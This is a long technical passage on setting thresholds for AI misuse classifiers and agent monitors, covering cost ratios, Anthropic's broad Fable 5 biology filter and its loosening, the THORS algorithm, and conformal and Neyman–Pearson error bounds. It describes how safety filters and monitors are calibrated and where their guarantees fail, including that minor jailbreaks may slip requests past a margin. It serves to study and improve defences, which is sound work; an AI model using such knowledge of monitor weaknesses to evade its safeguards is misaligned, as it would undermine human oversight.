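In a million prompts with 100 short attacks, the lower weight would wrongly flag about 4,900 fewer benign prompts and miss 8 more attacks. That is about 600 false positives avoided per extra miss, which is a good trade if r is 200 and a bad one if r is 1,000. If all the attacks were rewritten as stories, the lower weight would miss 27 more attacks than the higher one, and would avoid only about 180 false positives per extra miss. It would then be a slightly bad trade even if r were 200. The choice of threshold thus depends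 on which attacks the operator expects as well as on r.

The comparison may involve more than a change of threshold, because the team also used the same weights to choose which of each probe's 100 training runs to keep.

The weights also affect which classifier looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no adjustable threshold, so its error rates are the same under both weightings. It had the lowest weighted test error when misses had a weight of 5, but seven other classifiers had a lower error when misses had a weight of 1. An operator should therefore have at least a rough idea of r before choosing a classifier.

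### The Claude Fable 5 biology filter

Claude Fable 5 had a much more cautious filter. At launch on June 9, 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user each time. It said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Together, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers biology, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, and it includes both correct and mistaken flags.

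Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains more fully why the company blocked almost all biology queries despite expecting many false positives. The company had found in tests that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Compared with that delay, a biology student who got an answer from Opus instead of Fable 5 lost little, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner.

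Anthropic's filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, which is what the cost rule recommends when r is large. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. It expected the larger margin to miss fewer harmful requests and to limit what minor jailbreaks could do, since they might get requests in the margin past the filter but not the more dangerous ones. Anthropic has not published a probability or a cost ratio for the margin.

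Users complained about the blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped mid-task and a running joke among observers, one of whom remarked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The louder protest in June was about a separate safeguard, the hidden limits on AI development.

In early August, Anthropic updated the biology filter and reported that fallbacks had dropped by about 85%, but it has described this figure in two ways. In the August announcement, Anthropic said the drop was in all biology-related fallbacks across its products, as measured in its own tests. In September, it said the filter now flagged benign requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often. Only the September description is of a fall in an FPR, and only for one kind of benign prompt. If the launch filter flagged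 nearly all of those prompts, the new one would still flag about 15% of them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

An operator can reduce false positives by raising the threshold or by improving the classifier, but raising the threshold also lets more misuse through. In the running example, suppose the filter starts at a threshold of 1.5, where both error rates are 6.68%. Raising the threshold to 2.33 would cut the FPR by 85%, to 1%, and increase the miss rate to 25%. A classifier that separated the classes better, with a mean score of 3.83 for harmful prompts instead of 3, could reach the same FPR with the miss rate still at 6.68%.

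Anthropic changed the classifier by rewriting the rules that define which content to block, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, producing new training data and retraining the model. A better classifier can let more requests through at the same cost ratio. If a classifier can't distinguish a question about lab results from one about growing a pathogen, it assigns both the same probability of harm, and the filter has to treat them alike. With a classifier that can distinguish them, the question about lab results may fall below the same threshold.

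But the new rules also changed what counts as a correct flag, and Anthropic may have moved the threshold too. It gives no miss rate, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Separating the effects would require the false positive and miss rates of both the old and new classifiers on the same prompts, labelled by the same rules.

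The change to the cybersecurity filter a month later raises a similar problem. Anthropic describes it in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which its predecessor's filter had restricted. Those requests would have stopped being flagged even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

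### Whether a catastrophe can have a price

A cost ratio puts a deadly pandemic and a student's wasted afternoon on the same scale. One objection is that no number of inconvenienced students adds up to a mass killing, so it is morally wrong to trade one for the other at any rate. Another is that the ratio would be made up, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate the chance that a missed request causes one. Honest guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand.

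The usual reply is that an operator who refuses to name a price sets one anyway. If the filter lets through a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and the operator is minimizing expected cost, then r can be at most 9,999. More generally, if L is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, the implied price is

r = (1 − π)/(πL).

In the running example, a threshold of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 90, so an operator who picked it by feel has in effect treated a miss as 111 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss were infinitely bad, the filter would have to flag every prompt with any chance of harm, even a request for a cake recipe. Anthropic accepted some risk even with the launch version of Fable 5, which it released while acknowledging that no model is likely to be fully resistant to jailbreaks.

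The reply is right about consistency, but it doesn't show that the implied cost ratio is a good one or that the operator believes in it. The operator may have chosen the threshold to meet a legal requirement or to match the number of reviewers available. Calculating the implied ratio also requires the base rate, which may be a guess.

Still, the implied cost ratio is a useful check. An operator who learns that the current threshold treats missing one possible bioweapon request as equal to wrongly blocking 111 questions may well decide that 111 is too low, even without being able to name the right number. Kramár and colleagues did something similar when they changed their first weights after seeing the miss rates those weights produced. The objection counts most against presenting r as a precise measurement. An operator who finds any such ratio unacceptable can limit one error rate instead,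 though that limit will also imply a ratio.

### Costs that differ between prompts

Using a single r assumes that every miss is equally bad. If the costs vary, the same rule applies with each prompt's own cost ratio, and the filter may need to flag a prompt that is less likely to be harmful than one it lets through. Suppose one prompt has a 0.05% chance of being harmful and a cost ratio of 10,000, and another has a 1% chance and a cost ratio of 50. The filter should flag the first and let the second through, although the second is twenty times as likely to be harmful. No single threshold on p can produce that result. The operator needs either separate thresholds for different kinds of harm or a score that estimates expected damage.

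Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories for Fable 5. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses), until the company can better identify legitimate users. They allow many low-risk dual uses but block a large fraction because of the safety margin. They should allow benign work, such as debugging.

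The user's identity matters too. A request to exploit a software flaw is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a vetted security company, and blocking it harms that company more than it would most users. Both are reasons to let the request through. With Anthropic's November 2026 models, vetted organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), while everyone else gets Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards in both areas.

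When an operator uses a single threshold, C_FN has to be the average damage of the misses, and a few severe cases can account for most of it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks has levels that are each "several times more serious than the last". As an illustration, if each level is five times as serious as the last, and 100 misses include 70 at the lowest harmful level, 20 at the second, 9 at the third and 1 at the top, the ten worst account for about two-thirds of the total damage. If a miss at the lowest level counts as 1, an operator who estimated C_FN from a typical miss would get 1, but the average is 5.2.

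### Acting on an uncertain ratio

An operator who is unsure about r can still use the rule. Expected cost is linear in C_FN, so if C_FP is known and the uncertainty about r is unrelated to which prompts are harmful, the best threshold is the one for the mean value of r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The mean is 3,700, well above the middle value of 1,000, so uncertainty of this kind is a reason to flag more prompts. In the running example, using the mean instead of the middle value lowers the threshold from 2.27 to 1.83 and the average cost from 97,500 units to about 78,400.

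If the cost of a false positive is also uncertain, the operator should average each cost and then divide, because averaging the ratio can give a different answer.

Small errors in r have little effect on the total cost. If the true value is 1,000 and the operator uses 2,000, the total cost in the running example rises by about 8%. Using 100 raises it by about 50%, and using 10,000 more than doubles it. It is therefore worth some effort to get the order of magnitude right, but not to decide between 1,000 and 1,500.

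The mean is much less helpful when someone assigns a small probability to an enormous cost. With a 99% chance that r is 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is a million, the mean is about 11,000, of which 10,000 comes from the unlikely case. The threshold then depends on a 1% guess that nobody can check. The operator can calculate the threshold for several plausible values of r and see how much the filter's behaviour changes. If the same threshold is nearly best for all of them, disagreement about r doesn't matter. If not, the operator at least knows which assumption determines the result.

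An operator can also revise the threshold later, which favours starting cautiously when the worst harm would be irreversible. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology filter after two months, but it could not have undone a successful attack. In the meantime, though, the operator will hear more about blocked harmless questions than about missed attacks, because users complain when they are blocked and attackers who get through have good reason to keep quiet. The operator will therefore mostly face pressure to raise the threshold, whatever the true cost ratio is.

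## Minimising cost over ranked scores

An operator with a cost ratio and a labelled calibration set can choose a threshold without converting scores to probabilities. In empirical cost minimisation, the operator counts the errors each possible threshold would have made on the calibration set, multiplies each kind of error by its cost, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. This method uses only the order of the scores, so a guard's overconfidence doesn't affect the result.

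### Why only the observed scores need trying

Error counts change only when the threshold passes the score of a calibration prompt. All thresholds between two neighbouring scores flag the same prompts, so they have the same cost. A set of n prompts therefore gives only n thresholds worth trying, plus the option of flagging everything. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses the same fact for classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. Each example's loss changes once, at that example's confidence, so the chosen threshold is always one of the observed confidence values.

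Most of the n candidate thresholds can't minimise the cost. Raising the threshold past a benign prompt removes a false positive and lowers the cost, while raising it past a harmful prompt adds a miss and raises the cost. Unless flagging everything minimises the cost, the best threshold is therefore at a benign score that is either directly below a harmful one or at the top of the list.

### THORS, line by line

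Tian and Zhang turned this search into an algorithm, THORS. They assume that correct decisions cost nothing, and write β for the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss, so β = 1/r. The filter flags a prompt if its score is strictly above the threshold. The steps are:

1. Score the n calibration prompts and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Set two counters to zero, k₀ for benign prompts and k₁ for harmful ones.
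3. Go up the list, adding one to the counter that matches each prompt's label. At rank k, the counters show how many prompts of each class the filter would let through if the k-th score were the threshold.
4. At each rank, calculate π₁·k₁/n₁ − β·π₀·k₀/n₀. Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful prompts in the set, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two classes.
5. Return the score at the rank where this value is lowest.

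The formula in step 4 is the expected cost with a constant left out. The estimated miss rate at rank k is k₁/n₁, and the estimated FPR is 1 − k₀/n₀. If one miss has a cost of 1, the expected cost per prompt is π₁·k₁/n₁ + β·π₀·(1 − k₀/n₀). The term β·π₀ is the same at every rank, so dropping it doesn't change which rank has the lowest cost.

Sorting n scores takes time proportional to n log n, and finding the lowest-cost threshold then takes a single pass. A grid search that recounts the errors at each threshold needs one pass per threshold.

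The algorithm calculates a cost at every rank, so it can choose a cut between two equal scores, which no threshold can make. Tian and Zhang assume that scores vary continuously, which makes ties negligible. Some guards badly violate this assumption, such as the one in Na's tests whose scores were nearly all zero or one. Calculating the cost only at the last member of each group of equal scores fixes the problem. The loop also starts at rank 1, so it never calculates the cost of flagging everything.

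### A false base rate hidden in the calibration set

In this example, 12 calibration prompts have the labels 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1, from lowest to highest score, where 1 means harmful. Only the 4th, 8th and 10th scores can be the cost-minimising threshold, because only they belong to benign prompts with a harmful one directly above. The middle columns give the total cost on the 12 prompts, in units of the cost of one miss. The last column gives the cost per million live prompts when one in 10,000 is harmful, in units of the cost of one false positive.

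| Threshold | Benign flagged | Harmful missed | Cost, β = 0.2 | Cost, β = 0.5 | Cost, β = 0.001 | Live cost, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th score | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.004 | 500,000 |
| 8th score | 1 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.001 | 150,000 |
| 10th score | 0 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50,000 |

At β = 0.2, a miss is as bad as five false positives, and THORS picks the 4th score as the threshold. At β = 0.5, it picks the 8th. At β = 0.001 (r = 1,000), it picks the 4th again. That threshold blocks half of all benign prompts, and its cost on live traffic is ten times that of the 10th score.

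The mistake comes from π₁, which THORS estimates as n₁/n, the share of harmful prompts in the calibration set (one third here). The class sizes then cancel and the formula becomes (k₁ − β·k₀)/n, which adds up costs on the calibration set. That is correct if the set is a random sample of live traffic. But at this base rate, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about one harmful prompt, so developers add attacks to have enough harmful prompts to measure.

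Every added attack makes the threshold more cautious. If π̂ is the share of harmful prompts in the calibration set and π the true base rate, the operator who enters r is in effect using

r × [π̂/(1 − π̂)] × [(1 − π)/π].

In the example, a cost ratio of 1,000 acts like a ratio of about 5 million. Attacks make up 88% of the prompt-injection examples of Lan and colleagues, so with those examples a cost ratio of 100 would act like a ratio of 7.3 million on traffic with one attack in 10,000.

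The correction is to use an estimate of the live base rate in step 4 and take only k₀/n₀ and k₁/n₁ from the calibration set. With π₁ = 0.0001, the formula picks the 10th score. A reliable choice still requires many more than eight benign prompts. None of the eight scored above the 10th score, but that would happen about 6% of the time even if the true FPR were 30%, and an FPR of just 5% would double the live cost.

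### How THORS did on three datasets

Tian and Zhang tested THORS on three public datasets, none of which involves AI misuse. The first holds 60,000 records of truck failures, of which 1,000 (1.7%) involve a particular system and form the positive class. The second is for predicting which people earn more than $50,000, and 24% of its examples are positive. The third is for sorting signals recorded by a telescope, and 35% are positive. They ran four classifiers on each dataset and repeated every run 20 times.

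THORS competed with four other ways of taking costs into account:

- Theoretical thresholding applies the probability rule, with a threshold of 1/(1 + r).
- Empirical thresholding searches a range of thresholds for the one with the lowest cost.
- MetaCost estimates probabilities from classifiers trained on many resamples of the training data, relabels each training example with the class that has the lower expected cost, and trains again.
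- Rejection sampling keeps training examples with a probability proportional to their cost, so the classifier sees relatively more of the expensive kind.

The table gives the average test costs for linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier that Tian and Zhang used on all three datasets. The last row is an estimate from the size of the benign class.

| Method | Trucks | Income | Telescope |
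|---|---|---|---|
| THORS | 13,025 | 35,689 | 23,924 |
| Theoretical thresholding | 29,770 | 36,252 | 23,833 |
| Empirical thresholding | 33,598 | 45,749 | 24,500 |
| MetaCost | 33,802 | 39,382 | 25,301 |
| Rejection sampling | 34,464 | 39,492 | 24,334 |
| Flagging everything | about 118,000 | about 49,400 | about 24,700 |

THORS does best by far on the truck data, where the positive class is rarest. On the telescope data, MetaCost does worse than flagging everything, and no other method does much better.

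THORS had the lowest average cost in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, and was within 2% of the lowest in the other four. These results are strong, but they don't support the paper's statement that THORS "can always induce the lowest cost". THORS took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on a laptop, compared with 9 to 54 seconds for empirical thresholding and less than a second for rejection sampling.

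Some of THORS's largest wins are partly due to weak competition. With logistic regression on the truck data, theoretical thresholding cost nearly ten times as much as THORS. But Tian and Zhang had already trained that model with cost weights, so applying the threshold of 1/(1 + r) afterwards counted the cost ratio twice. THORS doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so weighting that distorts them without reordering them has no effect.

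The reported totals also don't fit the stated costs. The paper gives the cost of a false positive as 1 on the truck data and 20 on the telescope data. Yet three combinations of method and classifier have the same average cost on the truck data, 117,962, which is ten times the number of benign records in the test set. Flagging every record would produce this total if each false positive cost 10, and the telescope results show the same pattern. The experiments therefore seem to have used cost ratios of 50, 10 and 10, not 500, 10 and 5.

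These results are weak evidence about performance at a base rate of one in 10,000. The validation and test sets were random splits of the same data, so their class proportions matched and the false base rate described above could not arise.

### What the bounds promise

Tian and Zhang also prove bounds on the error rates. Write Bin(n, x) for the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability x. For a threshold with k₀ benign and k₁ harmful calibration scores at or below it,

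P(FPR ≤ x) ≥ P(Bin(n₀, x) ≥ n₀ − k₀ + 1)

P(FNR ≤ x) ≥ P(Bin(n₁, x) ≥ k₁ + 1).

The FPR bound comes from counting benign calibration scores. The threshold is the k₀-th lowest of the n₀ scores, so its FPR is at most x if that score is in the top share x of all benign scores. This happens when at least n₀ − k₀ + 1 of the calibration scores, the k₀-th and all those above it, fall in that top share. Each benign score does so with probability x, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

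If 10 of 10,000 benign prompts score above the threshold, the measured FPR is 0.10%, and the formula gives 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most 0.17%.

The same argument shows that the average FPR is at most (n₀ − k₀ + 1)/(n₀ + 1) and the average miss rate is at most (k₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 1). Weighting these two bounds by the costs and class shares gives a bound on the average cost per prompt. With the threshold at the 10th of the 12 scores, the bounds are 11% for the FPR and 60% for the miss rate, although the measured rates were 0% and 50%.

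The paper then gives two bounds on the total cost for N new prompts. The proof of one wrongly treats the error terms for the new prompts as independent, so that chance errors largely cancel out in the sum. All N prompts share the same threshold, so if it is poor by chance, it affects all of them. For 10,000 new prompts, this bound understates the standard deviation of the total by a factor of 100.

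The other bound adds a margin ε to both error rates and holds with a probability of at least

1 − N·[exp(−2ε²n₀) + exp(−2ε²n₁)].

This limit is conservative because the factor N is unnecessary with a single threshold. It is also loose when one class is rare. On the truck data, where about 400 of the 24,000 validation records were positive, the 95% limit was about 3.5 times the bound on the average cost, compared with about 1.3 times on the other two datasets.

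### Choosing and measuring on the same scores

The binomial formula holds for a rank fixed in advance. Tian and Zhang's proof treats the chosen rank as fixed, but THORS picks the rank with the lowest measured error cost on the same labelled scores, so the measured errors at that rank tend to be too low.

If a classifier's scores are random numbers, its true FPR and miss rate add up to 100% at every threshold. But if we choose the threshold that minimises cost on 100 benign and 100 harmful calibration prompts, with both errors equally costly, the rates measured on those prompts add up to about 92% on average. The classifier appears to have some skill only because we searched for the best threshold on the same prompts we used to measure the rates.

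Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the same optimism on real medical data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled the results of 44,503 people who had taken a depression questionnaire, about 10% of whom had major depression. They treated this pool as the whole population and drew 1,000 random samples from it at each of four sizes. In each sample they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of depressed people it caught) and specificity (the share of other people it cleared). This cutoff also minimizes cost when the miss rate and the FPR have equal weights.

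| People per study | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within one point of its true value. The error fell mainly on the rarer class because a study of 100 people contained only about ten with depression. A misuse filter has the same imbalance, so a threshold chosen with a few dozen attacks will probably miss a larger share of attacks in use than in the calibration set, even if the attacks stay the same.

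### A fresh sample, or a bound on every threshold

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) studies a closely related problem. Conformal prediction produces sets of possible answers that contain the true one with a probability chosen beforehand, say 95%. An analyst who sees that the sets are too large and switches to 80% loses the guarantee. The paper describes two remedies, and both also work for a threshold.

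One option is to count the errors on a separate test set. The threshold then doesn't depend on the test prompts, so the binomial formula applies. If the classifier flags 10 of 10,000 fresh benign prompts, the operator again has 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.17%. An operator who moves the threshold after seeing the result needs another fresh sample.

The other remedy is a bound that covers all thresholds at once, so that it remains true for whichever one the operator picks. The best-known is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured share of scores above t differs from the true share by at most

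√[ln(2/δ)/(2n)]

for every threshold t simultaneously. With 10,000 benign prompts and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1.4 percentage points. A threshold with a measured FPR of 0.1% could then have a true FPR of almost 1.5%, so the bound is far too coarse for a budget of 0.1%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million benign prompts. For miss rates estimated from 100 attacks, the margin is nearly 14 points.

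Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply this inequality to a detector that learns only from safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. If the operator sets the threshold to give an FPR of q on m independent safe examples, the true FPR is at most q plus the DKW margin, with probability at least 1 − δ. They report results at an FPR of 5%, where a margin of 1.4 points would be tolerable. They note that controlling the FPR does not limit the miss rate. They offer this calibration step as a procedure for deployment and did not include it in their experiments.

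DKW uses the same margin at every FPR, which makes it wider than necessary at low ones. With 10,000 examples, an estimate near 50% can be off by about a percentage point, but an estimate near 0.1% varies much less. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla recommend a band by Dümbgen and Wellner that accounts for this difference. At the extremes, its width shrinks roughly in proportion to (log log n)/n, much faster than DKW's 1/√n.

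A simpler way to get a tighter bound is to limit the choice of thresholds. Suppose the operator writes down 100 candidates before seeing the calibration scores, and applies the binomial formula to each with a 0.05% chance of failure. The chance that any of the 100 bounds fails is then at most 5%, so the operator can choose any candidate after seeing the scores and still use its bound. If the chosen candidate flags 10 of 10,000 benign prompts, its FPR is at most 0.25%. That is higher than the 0.17% from a fresh sample, but it needs no extra data.

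Total cost is harder to guarantee than the FPR, because it can fall and rise again as the threshold moves. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analysed a rule that takes the first of m candidate settings whose estimated loss on n examples is within a target. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount of order √(ln m/n), and they prove that this rate can't be improved in general for that rule. With 10,000 examples, their limit on the excess is 1.8 points for 100 candidates and 1.9 points for 200, so a finer grid loosens the guarantee only slightly. Like DKW, this limit doesn't account for the loss varying little when errors are rare, but they also derive tighter versions that use the variance.

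These are worst cases, and the typical penalty for choosing a threshold can be much smaller. Angelopoulos shows that it depends on how much the loss changes when one example is removed from the calibration set. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images, he estimated the penalty at 0.6 points by resampling the data, but he has no proof that such estimates are reliable.

Benign examples are plentiful enough for the operator of a misuse filter to set aside a fresh sample for the check, but attacks are scarcer. An operator who has 100 attacks and holds out 50 has only 50 left for choosing the threshold. If the filter then misses 12 of the 50 held-out attacks, the miss rate could still be as high as 36% at 95% confidence. An operator who needs a guarantee only on the FPR can avoid the selection problem with the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which computes the threshold's rank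 from the number of benign examples before using any scores.

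## Capping one error rate with quantiles

An operator who can't settle on a cost ratio can cap one error rate and minimize the other. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing. For a misuse filter, the cap is usually a false-positive budget α, the highest FPR the operator will accept. The best threshold is then the lowest one that stays within the budget, because a higher one would miss more attacks.

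If the operator knew the exact distribution of benign scores, that threshold would be the 1 − α quantile of that distribution, the score that a share α of benign prompts exceed. With only a sample of benign prompts, the operator has to estimate the quantile and allow for error in the estimate.

### Why matching the measured rate fails half the time

Suppose the FPR budget is 0.1% and we set the threshold so that exactly 10 of 10,000 benign calibration prompts score above it. This meets the budget on the sample, but the true FPR has a 58% chance of exceeding it. The sample may happen to contain few high-scoring prompts, which makes the threshold too low, and this is about as likely as the opposite error.

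Tong, Feng and Li demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), using 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each. They set each threshold so that the measured FPR was at most 5%, but the true FPR exceeded 5% for about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the benign sample, did no better.

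Their solution is the umbrella algorithm, which works with any classifier that gives scores. The operator holds out n benign prompts from training, sorts their scores and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold. The filter flags any prompt that scores strictly above the threshold.

The right k comes from the same counting argument as the FPR bound for THORS. Let q be the true 1 − α quantile of benign scores. The threshold breaks the budget when at least k of the n calibration scores are below q, and the chance of this is

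v(k) = P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator picks a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, and uses k*, the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. This gives the lowest threshold that meets the tolerance, and so the fewest misses.

The rank depends only on n, α and δ, so the operator can calculate it before scoring any prompts. If scores are tied, the chance of failure is at most v(k).

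The table gives the result for a budget of 0.1% and a tolerance of 5%. The last column is the running example's miss rate at the average FPR in the column before it.

| Benign calibration prompts | Rank k* | Prompts above the threshold | Average true FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 9,996 | 4 | 0.050% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 99,917 | 83 | 0.084% | 56% |
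| 1,000,000 | 999,053 | 947 | 0.095% | 54% |

With a small sample, the filter must stay well under its false-positive budget to be reasonably sure of keeping to it, so it misses more attacks. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of the umbrella algorithm. More benign data lets the filter run closer to its budget and catch more attacks, even though the data doesn't improve the classifier itself.

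The umbrella algorithm moves the threshold to keep the error rate within a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues instead propose a calibration step that adds a margin to the limit and leaves the threshold unchanged.

### The smallest sample that can support a cap

The most cautious choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest calibration score. It still fails if all n scores happen to be below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. A guarantee is therefore possible only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

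n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% cap at 95% confidence, this gives a minimum of 59 examples. For a 0.1% cap, the minimum is 2,995 at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. At 95% confidence, the minimum is roughly 3/α, where α is the cap.

Capping the error rate at 5% with 90% confidence requires at least 45 examples, and capping it at 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29. The 2016 preprint by Tong and colleagues swaps these two figures.

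The sample size is the number of independent examples. For monitors that watch an AI agent through many steps, *E-valuator* (2025) records only the highest score from each run and applies the binomial formula to those maxima, so a false alarm at any step counts as one error for the whole run. Likewise, 100 conversations of 50 turns each count as 100 examples, not 5,000.

### Which class to cap

In medicine, the usual choice is to cap misses. Tong and colleagues give the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is the worse error. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* points out that capping misses is the same problem as capping the FPR, with the labels swapped.

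A miss is also the worse error for most misuse filters, so an operator might prefer to cap the miss rate. But doing so requires a sample of attacks, and with 100 attacks the lowest cap the operator can guarantee at 95% confidence is about 3%. To guarantee that cap, the operator must set the threshold at the lowest of the 100 attack scores. In the running example that score is typically about 0.5, where the filter flags about 31% of benign prompts. Even if the operator knew the distribution of attack scores exactly, a 3% cap on misses would mean flagging 13% of benign prompts.

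Attacks are also rarely independent. A developer can generate 3,000 attack prompts from 30 jailbreak templates, but if the classifier misses one prompt, it will probably miss many others from the same template. The binomial formula assumes that all 3,000 are independent, so it would give far too much confidence.

Tong and colleagues applied their method to data on mass killings by states, in which only 60 of the 6,365 observations came before a killing. They wanted to cap the share of such observations that the classifier missed. They concluded that keeping the false alarm rate to 40% would mean accepting a cap of about 20%, at 90% confidence.

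Examples from a scarce class are also needed for training. Wang and colleagues describe a case with 50 examples of each class, where a 5% cap at 90% confidence would use 45 of the 50 in the capped class to set the threshold and leave five for training. Their own method uses the same examples to train the classifier and set the threshold. In a simulation, its error rate in the other class was 45%, compared with 61% for the umbrella algorithm. However, it assumes that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, which is hard to justify for prompts. An operator who buys a trained guard mostly avoids having to divide scarce examples between training and setting the threshold.

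Benign prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones, and the operator may not need to label them. If a filter flags at least as large a share of harmful prompts as of benign ones, its FPR can't be higher than the share of all traffic it flags. A threshold that keeps the overall flag rate under 0.1% therefore keeps the FPR under 0.1%. The few attacks in the sample raise the threshold slightly, so the filter misses some more harmful prompts, but the FPR stays within the limit.

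### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one threshold

Split-conformal calibration uses a simpler rank, k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new benign prompt is exchangeable with the n calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. Its score therefore exceeds the k-th lowest calibration score with probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

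The conformal guarantee covers the average true FPR over all the calibration samples that a researcher might have drawn. The researcher uses only one of those samples, and each would give a different threshold with its own true FPR. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains this distinction for a test of whether a language model has memorized a text.

The table compares three ranks for 10,000 benign prompts and a budget of 0.1%.

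| Method | Rank | Prompts above the threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the measured rate | 9,990 | 10 | 0.110% | 58% |
| Split-conformal | 9,991 | 9 | 0.100% | 46% |
| Umbrella, δ = 5% | 9,996 | 4 | 0.050% | 3% |

The split-conformal threshold is only one rank above the naive one. Its FPR is right on average across calibration samples, but a particular threshold could easily have a true FPR of 0.06% or 0.15%. An operator who applies one threshold to a million prompts is stuck with that threshold's FPR, though frequent recalibration would bring their FPR closer to the average over time.

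The conformal rank needs only exchangeability, whereas the binomial formula needs independent draws from one distribution. It also works with a smaller sample, since 999 benign prompts are enough for a 0.1% cap.

*E-valuator* notes that if the FPR is at most α with probability 1 − δ, then the average FPR is at most α + δ. This bound can be very loose. With α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, it is 5.1%, while the exact average for the umbrella threshold in the table is 0.05%.

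*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the split-conformal rank in a guardrail for AI agents, again taking the highest score from each safe run. When the sample of n runs is too small, the formula gives rank n + 1, which doesn't exist, so the paper uses the highest score in the sample instead. This gives the guardrail a threshold, but the guarantee no longer holds.

On held-out runs from the benchmark used for calibration, DreamGuard's FPR was 3.7%. All the detection rates and FPRs the paper reports for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, so this was probably one false alarm in 27 safe runs. That result is compatible with a true FPR as high as 16%. With the same thresholds, the FPR ranged from 9.8% to 29.4% on three other benchmarks. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover those benchmarks, because their runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

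### What coarse scores do to a cap

A cap is hard to use well when many prompts have the same score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on filters for phishing and spam emails. It compared a threshold chosen on a validation set with a split-conformal threshold from 2,000 legitimate emails, both with a target FPR of 1%.

| Model giving the scores | Distinct scores | FPR, validation threshold | FPR, conformal | Caught, validation threshold | Caught, conformal |
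|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

BERT, a small language model trained for this task, gave nearly continuous scores, and the choice of method hardly mattered. The prompted models stated probabilities but used only 10 or 11 distinct values, so the filter had to flag either all the emails with a given score or none of them. For GPT-4o, flagging the next group would have exceeded the budget, so the filter stopped at an error rate of 0.1% and left most of the budget unused.

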